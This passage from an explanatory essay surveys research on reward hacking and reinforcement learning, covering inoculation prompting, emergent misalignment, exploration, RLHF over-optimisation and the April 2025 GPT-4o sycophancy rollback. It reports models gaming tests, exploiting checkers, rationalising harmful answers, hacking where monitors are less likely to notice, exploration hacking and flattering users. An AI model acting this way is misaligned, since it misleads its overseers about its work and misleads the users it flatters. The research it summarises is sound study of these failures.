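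Second, the result is about reasoning written out as text. One reader pointed out that training on a line of reasoning obviously makes it more common, but that this doesn't establish Turner's older claim about computations inside the network. An update favours the easiest way to make the same tokens more likely, which could differ from the computation that first produced them. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help separate the two claims. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the team had not done it.

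### Permission to hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment at Anthropic, using reinforcement learning in coding environments that models could hack. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models that learned to hack also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tests. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on narrow bad behaviour produces worse and broader bad behaviour. Later training with human feedback removed the misalignment from answers to chat-like questions but left much of it in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

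The wider misbehaviour was far less common when the training prompt stated that hacking was acceptable. This permission changed what the hack meant but left its score the same, so a forecast based only on what scores highest would be the same for both versions. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from pretraining to associate hacking with being a bad assistant, and that permission interrupts this association. On this account, rewarding a hack also reinforced whatever the model took the hack to imply about itself.

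This is the inoculation prompting mentioned earlier, which two teams developed independently in 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered unrelated questions the same way. When they instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

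Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. This could matter because, in the update rule, the gradient for the chosen action's logit is 1 minus its probability. If a model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.01, a Spanish example produces a gradient of 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the gradient is only 0.05. Training then does little to make the model answer in Spanish, while the capitals are as surprising as before.

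They tested the idea by teaching a model arbitrary associations: it answered in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. A prompt that depended on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. They also found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three training datasets, one of which contained examples of reward hacking. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

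In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to several flaws that a poorly designed reward might reinforce. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen model entirely on hacks, programs that did nothing but pass the one visible test. Adding a request for such programs to the training prompts made the model write more correct solutions and fewer hacks when it was later tested without the request. With two of the four prompts they tried, it solved more problems than before training, presumably because it had learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

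Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The Qwen model was an exception. None of the prompts made it hack before training, but inoculation still worked. The explanation from surprise doesn't easily account for this, unless the prompts made hacks more likely without producing any. The technique can also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

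### Behaviour tied to a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation and other common remedies can leave the bad behaviour in place, but tied to a cue. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversation and code with unannounced security flaws. On standard test questions unrelated to code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. With that mixture, 25.0 per cent of answers were misaligned when an added instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data.

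Inoculation could produce a stronger version of this. In one experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and all the tests used a formatting instruction that those 90 examples shared. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31 per cent of the time. When training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never did so in tests without the prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the prompt in testing, the rate was close to 100 per cent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in a substantial share of answers.

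The effect seems to be weaker when a model trains on its own answers and when the answers include written reasoning, both of which are features of ordinary reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 was inoculated while learning to give false answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the original prompt 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the comparable rate was 18.4 per cent in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1 per cent after training on answers that included it. These differences may help explain why inoculation worked so well at Anthropic, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

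These findings fit Turner's revised account, in which an update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and they show how much of the prompt can count as the situation. They are weaker evidence about reward, because most of the experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples and did not score their outputs. Imitation and policy-gradient training share the same basic gradient, so the findings probably apply in part to reinforcement learning, but there the model's own behaviour keeps changing the examples it learns from.

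### Training against a character

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reinforcement learning to test whether a model's character could withstand a reward that opposed it. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with five rules. Three rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for America and for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check that the training had worked. They then gave the original model and the copies the same rewards for breaking the rules.

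One of these rewards was for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. The original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8 per cent of new requests of this kind before the training and 82 per cent after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps they were about level with the original. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some other prompts slowed the change, but they still reached 65 per cent. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution made no difference to the delay, so the rule can't have caused it.

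A forecast based only on what the reward favoured, ignoring the models' characters, would have been close to these final rates. The same reward produced similar behaviour, but the models reasoned differently. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in only 34 per cent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The character-trained models apparently still had their rules but had developed a habit of arguing around them.

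The other form of training used coding environments that the models could hack. It raised the original model's hack rate from 3 to 38 per cent on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a solution can pass only by hacking. The character-trained models learned to hack such tasks too. But on written tasks unlike anything in this training, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful", they hacked about half as often as the original model. On one of the two sets of coding tasks, other language models acting as monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to notice.

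Neither form of training produced the extreme emergent misalignment that the researchers tested for. So learning to hack doesn't always spread the way MacDiarmid and colleagues observed, though the small model and different method could explain the different result. Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or no reason, and found little difference. They trained only one model on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

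This experiment is the best support for the optimisation side's reply. Where training scored a behaviour repeatedly, the reward mostly overcame differences between the starting models within 120 steps. A defender of the optimisation account could restate it to say that, with enough training, the reward determines the behaviour it scores and other things determine the rest. Turner could accept nearly all of that, and the perfect-labels experiment is a reason to insist on the condition "with enough training".

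Whether "the rest" includes a general pursuit of reward is still disputed. The starting model, the prompt and the written reasoning all affected how training carried over to new situations, and developers can alter all three without changing the reward. It is therefore unsafe to predict a model's behaviour in new situations from its reward function alone. But a model that had learned to pursue its grader's approval could have produced some of the same results, including the hacks on new coding tasks. None of these experiments changed what a model believed about its grader, so they can't rule out this explanation.

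## Exploration: behaviour that is never tried cannot be reinforced

In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, the reward could reinforce harmful answers and task hacking because the original model already produced a few of each before training. If a policy never produces a behaviour during training, no update depends on the score the reward would give it, even if that score would be high.

Someone using the optimisation-target frame looks for the highest-scoring behaviour and asks whether the policy is capable of it. Under the reinforcement frame, they would also ask how the policy would come to try that behaviour during training. Either the policy samples it outright, or it gets there through a series of steps that each earn some reward.

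### What the convergence theorems assume

For some reinforcement learning algorithms, there are proofs that they eventually find the best possible policy. One is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimate V(s) of the reward an agent can still collect from each state s. The algorithm sweeps through the table again and again, replacing each estimate:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γV(s′)

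Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state the action leads to, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimates converge to the true values as long as the sweeps keep covering every state.

To show what this guarantee implies, Turner uses the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps from home, travelling earns nothing, staying at home earns 1 per step, and γ is 0.99. The first sweep raises the estimated value of the place next to the drug, and each later sweep reaches one step further back, until the hundredth raises the estimate for home to about 370. Staying at home for ever is worth only 100, so the best policy is to travel to the drug.

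Value iteration requires all the rewards in advance, while Q-learning estimates the value of each state-action pair from experience. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, with a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. An agent that met this condition would have to take the drug many times and try every fatal action. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that perfect exploration includes dropping an anvil on your own head.

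Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit". He is right that they can't show that a policy must eventually exploit every flaw in its reward. But an agent could still exploit any particular flaw, since it can find one hack without trying everything else first.

Language models are far from meeting the condition. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a training run samples perhaps a few million. In principle, nearly all of these responses have a probability above zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training can't produce outputs that started with a probability of exactly zero, and that limited sampling can narrow the range further. In practice, then, whether a hack can be reinforced depends on whether it is probable enough to turn up in the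 samples.

### How often a hack has to turn up

If a hack has probability p in each rollout (one sampled answer or run), the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100,000 rollouts, this gives:

| Probability per rollout | Chance of at least one appearance | Average number of appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 63% | 1 |
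| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically certain | 100 |

A hundred thousand rollouts is not a lot for a training run. In one experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 8 responses to each of 128 prompts at every training step, reaching 100,000 in about 98 steps.

A behaviour that appears once may still have little effect on training. GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group. If all eight answers to a problem fail, each reward equals the group's average of 0, so every advantage is zero and the reward changes nothing. The same happens if all eight pass. If one answer passes by using a hack, its advantage is about +2.65 when the other seven fail, but zero when they pass honestly.

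A hack therefore gains most on problems the policy can't yet solve honestly. Developers have good reason to train on hard problems, because a model learns nothing more from problems it always solves.

How fast a hack spreads after its first success depends on why it was rare. We can treat "hack" and "don't hack" as the two actions of the earlier policy, with a learning rate of 0.1. One success with an advantage of 2.65 multiplies the odds of hacking by about 1.7. A one-in-a-million hack is then still so rare that the next one is, on average, about 590,000 rollouts away. But a hack may also be rare because it takes many ordinary choices in a row. Twenty choices between two equally likely options also have a combined probability of about one in a million. If the same update applies to each choice, each probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.63, which makes the whole sequence about a hundred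 times more likely. So an unusual combination of ordinary steps can spread much faster than a single very unlikely idea. (Algorithms that divide the update by the length of the answer reduce this difference.)

### What makes a hack easier to find

The prompt can greatly affect how often a model hacks. When Azarbal and her colleagues instructed the model to pass the tests, 28 per cent of its answers contained hacks. At that rate, 93 per cent of groups of eight answers contain at least one hack.

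Prompts can also reveal a hack less directly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The simplest is to insert a particular string as a comment. A policy would have about a one in 141 trillion chance of guessing an arbitrary ten-letter string, so EleutherAI put hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. With these hints, a model can in principle work out each exploit.

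Training text used before reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises how MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their model on documents about reward hacks before training it in the coding environments. Ordinary pretraining text also contains plenty of advice on cheating tests. *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* quotes an observation by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton that strong priors from human data have reduced the reliance on exploration. Those priors should reduce the exploration needed to find hacks as well as honest solutions.

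A model that reasons about its grader may find hacks it has never read about. One of EleutherAI's harder exploits targets a checker that computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change those inputs to ones with known answers. A model is very unlikely to discover this by chance, but one that thinks about how the checker works might find it in a few sentences. If it thinks about the checker in 1 per cent of rollouts and finds the exploit in a tenth of those, it will do so in one rollout in a thousand. The toy model in *Physics of RL* represents this kind of help by giving a higher reward to runs that include reasoning about reward.

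Rewarding partial progress can have the largest effect. Suppose a hack takes four steps, and the policy takes each one with a probability of 1 in 30. If only the complete hack is rewarded, it turns up about once in 810,000 rollouts. If each step is rewarded, the first turns up about once in 30 rollouts. Training can then make that step common, so that the second also turns up about once in 30 rollouts, and so on. Anthropic has tested a sequence of this kind on language models, with a curriculum that led from easy gaming to reward tampering.

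### CoastRunners

CoastRunners, the boat-racing game mentioned earlier, had a flaw that was easy to find because every step towards it earned points. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly. However, the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect progress anyway and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

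Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

Even a boat that steers at random sometimes hits a target and immediately gets points. Turning back towards a target that has just reappeared earns more. The agent could probably learn to drive in a full circle through small improvements, without giving up points at any stage. Finishing the race takes a long stretch of competent steering and earns nothing beyond the points from targets.

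DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Shaping does not change which policy is best if it is "potential-based". The designer assigns every state a number, its potential, and the shaping reward for each move is the new state's potential minus the old state's. (If later rewards count for less, the formula also discounts the new state's potential.) Without discounting, a boat that returns to its starting state earns no net shaping reward for the lap. The deduction for dropping trash in the earlier example works the same way.

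In 2026, a critic argued that the result should not have surprised anyone who knew video games. Many games separate score from progress to give skilled players something else to work on once finishing becomes boring. In the Touhou series, for example, players get points for letting bullets almost hit them, which beginners should avoid. The critic had played CoastRunners and thought a few minutes were enough to see the problem. On this view, the agent did what it was rewarded for, much as a human speedrunner does, and the researchers alone were at fault.

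One reader who had occasionally cited the example replied that its point is that the researchers were surprised. Many such results look obvious only afterwards, and very intelligent people keep failing to predict what an optimisation will produce. Another reader took a middle position, arguing that designers can't be expected to foresee the particular exploit but should assume one exists and look for it.

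Knowing which behaviour scores highest wouldn't have been enough to predict what the agent learned, though. If the game had also hidden a million-point bonus behind a long detour with no targets, an expert player would have called the detour the best strategy, but the agent would probably still have ended up circling in the lagoon. In the actual game, the highest-scoring behaviour the researchers knew of was also easy to reach by reinforcement, so both frames predict it and the example doesn't help us choose between them.

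### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A related debate is whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. If training can only strengthen what a model already samples, this limits which reward hacks the model can learn, as well as which honest solutions.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. When k is large, pass@k therefore includes problems that the model solves only occasionally.

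The trained models did better than the original models on a single try, but worse when both had tens or hundreds of tries. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems at 128 tries before training than after. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent for a single try, but lowered it for 256 tries.

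Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25. In a separate check of only two problems, they found that the original model was quite likely to give the trained model's answers. In contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did expand the set of problems it could solve.

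The results come from fairly small models and mostly short training runs. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which a model acts over many turns, might lead to different results. It is also unclear what should count as "already able". As they note, even choosing tokens uniformly at random would solve every problem if k were astronomically large. They argue that 128 or 1,024 tries is realistic, but a large training run can sample far more answers than that.

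*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 tries before training. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, but other problems became unsolvable and increasingly offset the gain. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new ones. When the researchers used only updates from the hardest group of problems, the trained model could solve more problems on difficult benchmarks than the original model could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that Yue and colleagues' conclusion doesn't hold for training that follows a curriculum.

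Training could produce new abilities by combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which makes longer chains of reasoning possible. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the model gets each right 10 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 tries, so 256 tries will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the whole problem 59 per cent of the time, even though it may never have solved it in training. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of taste.

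*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how far models can learn completely new skills. It cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model already covers the desired answers well.

Studies of models' internals haven't settled whether training creates new behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were not noticeably active early in training but were by the end, and interprets them as behaviour built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since they examined different things. *Scaling Large Reasoning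 Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that during one long training run, the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others. It suggests that many of the apparent contradictions come from how well the original model already suited the task.

Training seems mostly to make existing behaviour more reliable, and sometimes to combine it into something the original model would almost never have produced. The same should hold for hacks. A model that can already read a test file, edit a file and reason about what a checker tests has the parts of many hacks, even if it has never combined them.

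### When difficult exploration protects

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Lukas Finnveden distinguished two kinds of environment. In some, reward matches the task almost perfectly unless the AI seizes control of the reward itself, so a policy could plausibly learn to care about the task without ever encountering the exception. In others, small mismatches are everywhere. An AI trained on human feedback, for example, may almost always be able to earn slightly more reward by working out what will make a person give it the highest score. Difficult exploration offers hardly any protection there, because the policy will encounter the mismatches in ordinary training. Byrnes replied that details of the algorithm, such as a penalty that favours certain kinds of policy, could still lead training to a policy that earns slightly less reward. This is possible, but a developer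 would need to know that the penalty favours the right policy.

Difficult exploration protects best against a flaw that the policy is very unlikely to find by chance, such as the hidden bonus. There must be no smaller rewards that lead towards the flaw, and nothing in the prompt or the model's knowledge that points to it. It also helps if the policy already does well honestly, because exploiting the flaw would then add little reward.

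This protection depends on the policy's abilities. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a hack in each rollout. Over 100,000 rollouts, it finds the hack 0.1 times on average. If a better model is a hundred times more likely to find it and trains on 10 million rollouts, that average rises to 1,000. More capable models also work for longer in each rollout, so they can try something, read the error message and try again before the result is scored.

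Better models also solve more tasks honestly, which leaves fewer tasks where hacking earns more reward, but developers tend to replace tasks that have become easy with harder ones. These opposing effects may partly explain why *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. The report does find that hacks have become more sophisticated as models have improved, from simple exploits to coordinated cyberattacks.

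A policy that influences what it tries also influences what training reinforces. Researchers have studied this under the name "exploration hacking" since 2025, including Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) in *Exploration Hacking*.

A hack that never occurs in training can still appear later, because updates also affect behaviour that the model hasn't tried. If a model has learned from easy hacks to look for weaknesses in whatever scores it, it may find a harder hack for the first time after training ends. Keeping a hack out of reach during training therefore protects against that hack only if the model hasn't learned from easier ones to search for it.

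## RLHF: when a learned reward is pushed too far

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many of the reward model's errors concern ordinary qualities of an answer, such as its length or how readily it agrees with the user. A language model's answers already vary in these ways, so it needs little exploration to find ones that the reward model overrates. The optimisation-target frame also works best in RLHF, where a short formula gives the highest-scoring policy and simple curves describe what happens as real training moves towards it.

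### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output one number for a prompt and a response. The standard way to fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns two scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores correspond to a 50 per cent chance, and a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88 per cent chance. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

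Some of the errors come from the annotators. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports agreement rates from earlier projects. Annotators agreed 68 per cent of the time in one project and 72 per cent in another. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting score for A is 0.85 higher than the score for B, whether the other 30 per cent were careless or had different tastes. The annotators may also be unrepresentative, since most projects recruited them from the United States or from the United States and Southeast Asia. According to the *RLHF Book*'s *Lecture 8*, preferences also change during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

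Other errors arise when the reward model generalises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length eventually adds nothing.

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball, and the people comparing video clips of it approved.

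### The best policy under a penalty

Developers know that the reward model is unreliable far from the responses it was trained on, so they usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The objective becomes:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, π is the policy in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the responses that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π shifts towards responses that π₀ rarely gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

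Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward model were perfect and the policy had explored everything. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation and dialogue models, which became repetitive and less fluent when trained only for reward.

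With the penalty, the best policy is:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, is short. Rearranging the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose a model gives a sound answer to some question with a probability of 0.99 and a flattering wrong answer with a probability of 0.01. The reward model scores the sound answer 1 and the flattering one 3. If β is 1, the formula gives the sound answer a weight of 0.99 × e¹, or 2.69, and the flattering one a weight of 0.01 × e³, or 0.20. The flattering answer's share is therefore about 7 per cent. Smaller penalties give very different results:

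| Penalty β | Share of flattering answers | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1% | 1.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 7% | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 2.94 | 4.3 |

The reward model makes the same error in every row. The error does little damage at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 the policy is almost always wrong, even though the average score, which developers see during training, is the highest yet.

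Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the starting model π₀ is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a penalty makes models degenerate, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues therefore credit RLHF's success to minimising a divergence.

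The Bayesian reading usefully corrects the picture of a policy that simply maximises a score. If the flattering answer had started at one in 100 million, even the best policy at β = 0.25 would give it only about 3 times in 100,000, so a forecast from the reward alone would be badly wrong. But this reading describes where training would end if it converged, not how it gets there. It also takes account of the starting model only through the probability that model gives each response. Two models that answer the training prompts identically, but for different internal reasons, have the same optimum on those prompts, and the formula doesn't determine what either will do on others.

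### Exploiting an error without any training

Best-of-n sampling exploits the same error without training the policy. Suppose the model in the example writes 100 answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system returns the flattering answer whenever it appears at all, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance is 15 per cent with the 16 answers used earlier, and over 99 per cent with 500.

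The language model's weights have not changed, so it would still flatter only one time in a hundred if asked for a single answer. Someone who used the reinforcement frame to predict the whole system's behaviour from the model's training history would be wrong, because the system optimises by searching over the model's outputs. Search and training can also combine. If developers then fine-tuned the model on the winning answers, 63 per cent of its training examples would be flattery, and training would build the error into the weights.

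### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how real quality changes as a policy is optimised harder against a faulty reward model. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

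The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- for best-of-n, R = d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and R is measured from the starting model's average. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then held for up to 60,000, a successful prediction of a kind that is rare in this debate.

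Larger proxies and more comparisons made the later decline less severe. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If policies were working out the reward model's weaknesses and aiming for them, the larger one should have been better at it. However, the team tested only two sizes and thought that neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

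Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. They do so because the simplest kind of error, random noise added to the gold score, would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. If both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed and vary equally, an answer whose proxy score is 2 above average has an expected gold score 1 above average. With this kind of error, harder optimisation never lowers the expected gold score.

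The penalty helped less than the formula for the best policy might suggest. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. It therefore affected quality much as stopping early would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws the same lesson, although Gao and colleagues had some evidence that other training settings could change the result.

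### When the error has a heavy tail

A KL penalty should work if large gains in score require large changes in behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that small changes can sometimes produce large gains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result requires the reward model's errors to be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

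Suppose the probability that the starting model gives an answer the reward model overrates by more than t is 1/t³. For t = 1,000, that is one answer in a billion. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 10 points to its average score at a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, a policy can gain the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 responses, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The true quality of its answers hardly changes. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, gaining 10 points this way would take a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

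In general, when the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily high and diverge arbitrarily little from the starting model, yet are no more useful than it. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes the best policy's true quality rise without limit.

The first of these theorems proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think score and divergence would more likely grow together. In the example, a policy would first have to sample a one-in-a-billion answer.

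They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Rewards for random text and for text written by a chat model looked mostly light-tailed. They then used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have meant a divergence of 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02 points.

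Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, but Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but scores mediocre ones too high about as often as too low, sometimes by a lot. The model is unbiased at every level of quality, but the most extreme scores all belong to mediocre answers, so selecting ever harder for high scores eventually favours them. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

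### How far more data would help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is well below log M, they are wasting preference data, and if it is well above, they risk optimising for errors. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M by only about 6.2, so 500 times as much data justifies only about 6 more nats of optimisation. The square root of log M, and with it the possible gain, rises by about 40 per cent.

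They tested the part about data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, while the square root of M explained only 80.3 per cent. Log M itself explained 99.0 per cent, and did slightly better than its square root when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is less certain than the very slow growth.

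Instead of training a policy, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled responses by e^(r/β) to approximate the best policy directly. Their rule therefore describes how far a learned reward can be relied on when the optimiser is ideal. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a learned reward in a released product came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about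 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

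Simple arithmetic shows how a small reweighting could do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 1.5 points lower on the thumbs signal. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, the frank answer leads by 0.5 on the combined score. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, although the scores on each signal are unchanged. Training against the combined score then pushes the model towards flattery instead of frankness.

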